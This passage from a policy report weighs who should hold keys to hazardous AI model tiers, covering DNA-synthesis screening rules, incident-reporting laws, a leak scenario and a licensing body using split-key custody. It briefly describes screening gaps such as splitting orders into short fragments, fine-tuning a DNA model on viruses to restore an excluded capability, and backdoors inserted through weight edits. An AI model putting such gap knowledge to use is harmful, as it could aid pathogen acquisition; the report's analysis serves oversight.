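On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that makes this screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

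The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the lab. They must not run a job unless approved screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. After a violation, an institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

The rules take full effect only in October 2027 and leave several ways around them:

- Private companies and individuals without federal funding can buy from any supplier, and a supplier that serves only them does not have to screen.
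- A buyer could order pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from several companies and join them together, as the biologist Kevin Esvelt warns in 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of an article in *Science*.
- Machines already in laboratories are exempt. The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it.
- Some methods of altering a microbe do not need DNA made from scratch.

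Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders to private buyers, but Congress has not passed such a law. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in asking for one in June, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

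Other governments are working on screening rules. The advocacy group ARI (2026) notes that the European Commission included screening in a biotechnology proposal. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to sell in the United States.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for 2030 of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. They also want to keep criminals from learning which suppliers would let an order through. A developer whose biology tier has leaked should therefore contact the authorities and the major suppliers privately. It can tell them which pathogens the tier might help with and ask them to review recent orders as well as new ones. This could stop a careless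 buyer, but probably not a skilled one who knows the gaps in screening.

### Legal duties to report

The developer may also have to tell a government, although many leaks of access fall outside the laws on AI incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these incidents mainly by their consequences, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about it.

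California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A leaked API key would usually not qualify, and neither would a leaked unlock key for weights that anyone may download, unless serious harm followed.

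New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives large developers only 72 hours to report. If a thief also obtained personal data from users' conversations, European privacy law sets a separate 72-hour deadline for telling the data protection authority.

A developer that waits for a legal duty to report a leaked unlock key could stay silent until somebody gets hurt. Contracts with key holders can partly address this by requiring both sides to report any suspected leak within a day.

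### One leak followed for 180 days

Suppose an employee of a vetted company accidentally publishes a key to a new cybersecurity tier on 5 December 2026. A criminal group copies the key that day, and the developer finds out on 19 December. The table compares an API key for a hosted tier with an unlock key for a published model.

| Day | API key for a hosted tier | Unlock key for a published model |
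|---|---|---|
| 0 | The group starts using the company's account | The group unlocks its own copy |
| 14 | The provider disables the key within about an hour and saves its records | The developer confirms the leak, stops sending out the key and warns software makers in general terms |
| 17 | Makers of affected software know which exploits the group obtained | Nobody knows what the group has found |
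| 19 | Deadline under the EU code if this counts as a serious breach | The same |
| 44 | The company has new credentials, and the cause is probably known | The search for the source ends, perhaps without an answer |
| 101 | At the pace Moody's measured, organisations have patched half of the exploited flaws reported on day 14 | The same for flaws the developer knew about, but the group can look for new ones |
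| 180 | The group has had no access through this key for 166 days | The group still has the tier |

Neither developer can undo what the group did in the first 14 days. At the speed of Anthropic's Windows test, the group could have written its first eight exploits before the end of day 1. The hosted provider can still make those exploits less useful, because it has a list of them and can help the affected companies fix their software. If the provider had noticed the leak on day 1, the group would have had 13 fewer days to collect more.

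The developer of the published model can help possible victims defend themselves, but it has to guess which software the group will attack. Giving trusted defenders the same tier on day 14 would let them search for flaws at the same time as the group. The developer can also refuse to release a stronger model under the same arrangement. If open-weight models have caught up by day 180, the leak may add little to what criminals could do without it.

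The outlook would be worse with a biology key. On day 180, 3 June 2027, the American screening policy would still be four months from taking full effect, and an open model might still not offer the same help. The team could keep working with suppliers and the police, and press governments to prepare vaccines and hospitals, but it would have no date after which it could stop worrying about the key.

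## Whether dual-use research oversight could distribute the keys

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their hazardous tiers, although Anthropic consults the US government about some applicants. A public body could make these decisions instead, much as the Federal Select Agent Program decides who may keep anthrax. This could work well for hosted models, where the provider could cut off anyone who lost their licence, but it would work badly for open weights, because the body could not take back an unlock key it had issued.

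### The case for an independent body

Research institutions already review dangerous biology research before it starts. Under the American policy of July 2026, a scientist whose project might become dangerous has to explain it to a committee at their institution and then to a national review body. A laboratory that wanted access to a virology tier for such a project could request it when submitting the project for review. The committee would know the laboratory and understand the experiment, whereas a reviewer at an AI company may have to judge an unfamiliar institution from a form.

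Scientists also often need a dangerous ability for one particular project, such as a vaccine against a new virus. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), make the project part of the test for access. They cover models trained on biological data to predict or design such things as proteins and viral genomes. They sort these tools into four risk levels and recommend stricter checks for people who want a copy of the model than for people who use a hosted version:

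| Risk level | Who may have a copy | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Such users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Such users with a specific project that requires the tool | Such users with a reason to use the tool |

A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact might belong at level 1. Level 4 might include a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested against new laboratory data on how variants behave. Before sending a copy of that model, the developer could check the applicant's grant documents and contact a colleague who knows about the project.

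Outside checks matter especially for biological models. Unlike chatbots, which can refuse suspicious requests, these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse any request, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Removing dangerous sequences from the training data helps only partly. The developers of the protein model ESM3 did this, but in adversarial tests it still often reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information.

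Supporters also argue that a neutral body would be fairer than a company choosing its own customers. A company earns money from the applicants it approves and may want to keep its best model from competitors. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warn that AI companies may lack the incentive to manage access responsibly when this conflicts with their duties to shareholders. Fable 5's hidden restriction on rival AI developers is an example of what can happen when one company both sells a model and controls access to it.

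Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, have the most developed plan for a neutral body, although the body would control data, not models. They want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules for newly produced data that could teach a model to make pathogens more dangerous. They think it should not be hostile to scientists or run by the people who fund them.

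### How the body would work

A body for hazardous tiers could combine these proposals with the rules for pathogens:

1. **Application.** An institution names the tier it wants, the project, and everyone who would have access, including administrators and contractors. It explains why the public version of the model is not enough.
2. **Project review.** A committee at the institution classifies the project under rules written by the body. The body itself reviews the most dangerous projects. Applicants get a decision by a fixed deadline and can appeal to an independent tribunal.
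3. **Vetting.** The body verifies each person's identity and searches official records. The employer confirms every few weeks that the person still works on the project.
4. **Custody.** Several officers from separate organisations each hold part of the body's key, so that none of them can use it alone.
5. **Register.** The body records who holds which grant, for what purpose and until when. Every grant expires unless somebody renews it.
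6. **Inspection.** Inspectors examine records of use and compare them with the approved project. They also check the computers from which people log in.
7. **Reporting.** Holders report a suspected leak within a day. The body does not punish an honest report of an accident.
8. **Sanctions.** The body can suspend a person immediately, and after a hearing it can fine an institution or ban it for several years.

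Clear rules would make the project review faster and more consistent. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American policies under which scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because committees can reach different answers. They want the Board to specify the virus families, kinds of data and amounts that need protection.

They sketch such rules in five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 4 would cover data that could teach a model how to make a virus with pandemic potential spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known strains do. Security would get stricter with each level, starting with access records and download limits at level 1 and adding hardware keys at level 2.

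At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they can run their programs on the data but cannot take it away. Staff would check the results before releasing them. The system would also stop scientists from exporting the weights of any model trained there on highly hazardous data. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers access to health records in a similar way, though not for training large AI models.

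Controlling data could make some open models safer without an unlock key, because an attacker needs suitable data to add an ability that the developer left out of training. Some members of Bloomfield's team tested this with Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. After the team fine-tuned it on human viruses, the model became better at predicting human viral sequences it had not been trained on and variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. But the proposal covers only new data, so attackers could still use data that is already public.

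### Matching the checks to the kind of access

A licence should also depend on what the holder can do with the model. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied this for outside evaluators, who test companies' closed models for dangerous abilities. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and had support from Google.

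Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model or misuse of its abilities. They consider permission to change a model's weights the most dangerous kind overall, because a user can remove safeguards or insert a hidden backdoor. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Querying the model is among the least risky kinds, although it still allows jailbreaks and distillation. A licensing body could therefore set stricter requirements for a laboratory that wants to fine-tune a model than for one that only wants to query it.

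The ratings are expert judgements, not measured leak rates, and Hurel and colleagues expect them to change as evidence accumulates. They also found that developers still decide on access case by case and use different words for the same level of access. They do not propose a licensing body, but one could adopt many of their security measures. For example, they recommend assessing a recipient's security before granting access, making credentials expire automatically and looking for accounts that are no longer used.

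According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, companies in other industries routinely give auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically and divide sensitive duties between several people. They also warn that AI companies may not have enough experienced staff to run these safeguards. A shared body could spare each developer from building its own system.

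### Splitting a key between officers

If one officer kept the body's key, that officer could misuse or lose it. Threshold sharing divides a secret into shares so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 42, and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. The body chooses a random slope, such as 7, and draws the line

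y = 42 + 7x

Officer 1 receives the value of y at x = 1, which is 49. Officer 2 receives 56 and officer 3 receives 63. If officers 1 and 3 meet, they can calculate

slope = (63 − 49) ÷ (3 − 1) = 7

key = 49 − 7 × 1 = 42

One officer has only a single point, and lines of every slope pass through it, so any key remains possible. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three officers, the body uses a curve with an x² term, because two points do not determine such a curve.

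Requiring more officers makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an election in which three trustees each had part of the key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the results. According to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee irretrievably lost his part, so the association had to void the election. heise online's *WTF* reports that the association decided to require only two of the three parts in future.

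Suppose each officer has a 5% chance per year of losing a share and a 1% chance of having it stolen, and that these events are independent:

| Officers needed | Chance that the body loses the key | Chance that thieves can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.003% |

Requiring three of seven officers protects well against both dangers at these assumed rates. But seven officers who work in one building and use the same software could all lose their shares to one fire or one break-in, so they should come from different organisations.

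The internet already relies on an arrangement like this to protect the master key that authenticates the top level of the system for translating website names into network addresses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to the companies that run the system. They attend signing ceremonies about once or twice a year, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, and other volunteers hold smart cards that can decrypt a backup after a catastrophe. Anyone can download the script, camera footage and signing records of the August 2026 ceremony from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* page.

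A licensing body could use its key in the same way, to sign the list of approved holders. Providers would check the signature before granting access to a hazardous tier. The body should require three officers to add a holder but let one officer on duty suspend a holder immediately, because waiting for a ceremony could leave a thief with access for months.

### Why the holder still needs the whole key

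The internet's master key stays inside its hardware, and only signatures come out. An unlock key for open weights has to leave its hardware, because the laboratory's own computer must use it to rearrange the weights. El Feghali and colleagues found that part of such a key is almost useless, so the officers would have to combine their shares and send the laboratory the complete key.

The laboratory could split the key again among three of its own scientists, but their computer would still need the whole key to unlock the model. The unlocked weights would then be in that computer's memory or on its disk. Anyone who copied them could use the model without the key, and could also work out the key by comparing them with the public file.

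Suppose the body sends the key to 40 laboratories with 20 users each, and each user has a 0.01% chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.9999^800 ≈ 7.7%

This is more than 2,000 times the 0.003% chance of theft from the seven officers. Adding officers would barely change the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the laboratories.

The officers could avoid sending the key by keeping their shares on their own servers, which would compute each answer together. The laboratory would then need those servers for every request. It would again have hosted access, but with far more computation, and would lose the main advantage of open weights.

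### What pathogen oversight would not solve

Inspectors can notice when a container of a pathogen is missing, and a thief needs equipment and some skill to grow more. Someone who copies a key leaves the original unchanged and can use the copy immediately. The register would show who received the key from the body, but not who has it now. The select agent programme had no reported thefts in 2024, but this is therefore weak evidence that a body could keep digital keys equally safe.

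Oversight of biology has also depended heavily on public money and on scientists reporting their own work. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the main American biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that accept grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has therefore helped to oversee work it also pays for. Bloomfield and colleagues think self-regulation throughout the process is probably inappropriate for data that could train dangerous models, and they want the same rules for all scientists, including those in private companies.

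Many users of a cybersecurity tier work for banks, software companies and security firms, so the threat of losing a research grant would not deter them. Developers could partly solve this problem by signing a contract to serve only licensed customers. But the contract would not bind a developer that didn't sign it, and a law would bind only developers within its jurisdiction. Kembery and colleagues warn that one poor decision to publish a model creates risks everywhere.

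Licence terms do little to restrain people who already have a copy of a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that China's military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade military use. Meta could object to such use but had no way to switch the models off.

Existing biosafety committees can judge a vaccine experiment, but their members may know nothing about software exploits. Security work also often isn't divided into projects; a bank, for example, has to defend its network every day. The body distributing the keys would therefore need separate reviewers for cybersecurity and would have to license a team's continuing work instead of a single study.

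Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing could save lives. A host could open a virology tier to thousands of scientists during an epidemic and close it afterwards. An oversight body that distributed unlock keys would have to either exclude most of those scientists or give them the capability permanently.

### Fairness and gatekeeping

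A neutral body could still favour large, established institutions. Carter and Butchello report that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have as good a reason to study a local virus as one at a famous university, but much less evidence to show a reviewer, such as a recognised email address, many publications or colleagues who can vouch for them.

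Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria to account for this. One wanted a person, not an automated check, to evaluate applicants, and another wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Hosted models could help because users don't need expensive computers or the skill to run the model themselves. The host still has to pay for computing and staff, and the interviewees expected a shared platform to be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay to build secure facilities and that users' fees help run them.

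Large AI companies could also benefit from complicated rules, because they can afford lawyers and inspections that small competitors cannot. If those companies supplied most of the body's experts, they could influence who gets access. The body should bar its reviewers from judging applications by their employers' competitors, and publish how many applicants it refuses from each country and type of institution.

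Supporters are right that a company is not a neutral judge, but someone refused by OpenAI can still apply to Anthropic. If every developer used the same licensing body, a wrong refusal would shut the applicant out everywhere. A single body would therefore be fairer only if applicants could appeal quickly to people who had not made the original decision. The NIH's committees for access to human genetic data are a discouraging precedent. They can take months, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that applicants find it difficult or impossible to appeal.

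A body run by one government would also have trouble winning trust abroad. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that some foreign users would find it hard to join a platform run by the US government. One said that scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear that their research would make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. ENISA's loss of access to Mythos in June 2026 gives foreign institutions another reason for caution. An international body might be more acceptable, but member governments would have to agree on whom to exclude, and they would probably disagree most about each other's militaries and intelligence services.

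### Three ways to use the body

The same body could license hosted access, approve keys that stay inside controlled hardware, or hand out keys for open weights.

| | Hosted access | Key inside controlled hardware | Key for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder gets | A credential | A machine that runs the model without revealing the key | The complete key |
| What inspectors can check | Records of requests | The machines, their software and any records they keep | Staff lists and storage rules, but not copies |
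| What happens when a licence ends | The provider closes the account | The machine stops at the next renewal | The key keeps working |
| What split custody protects | The signature on the list of holders | That signature and the decryption key | The key until its first delivery |
| Private and foreign users | The provider can require a licence from all of them | The supplier can too, but inspectors may need permission to enter | Anyone with a leaked key can avoid the body |
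| Small laboratories | Need little equipment, but depend on the provider | Need a costly machine | Need a computer that can run the model, but no provider |

Licensing hosted access best answers the objection about copying. The provider can see each use and stop the next one, although it cannot take back answers it has already given. It can also require private companies that receive no public money to hold a licence. Access could still be refused unfairly, and foreign users would depend on a provider and its government, so the oversight body would need published rules for suspending access.

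With controlled hardware, inspectors again have a physical object to count. They can check that each machine is in its registered location, still sealed and running approved software. But a holder could still attack the machine between inspections, and small laboratories might not be able to afford one. The body should offer this option only to institutions that cannot send their data off-site and that allow inspections.

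Distributing keys for open weights would address only the complaint about dependence, because no company or government could later cut off an honest laboratory. Reviewing projects and vetting people would make a leak less likely, but people the oversight body had refused could still use a leaked key. The body should not distribute such keys for an ability that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

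Biology is the best place to try licensed hosted access, because institutions already review projects there and some groundwork has begun. In February 2026 Yassif of NTI said the organisation would next define risk tiers for biological models and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, an international funder of vaccine development, plans tiered access to its own data and biological AI tools. A trial could send half of comparable applications to an independent panel and the other half to the developer's own reviewers. Both sets of reviewers should publish how long they take, whom they refuse and how often they later have to withdraw access for misuse.
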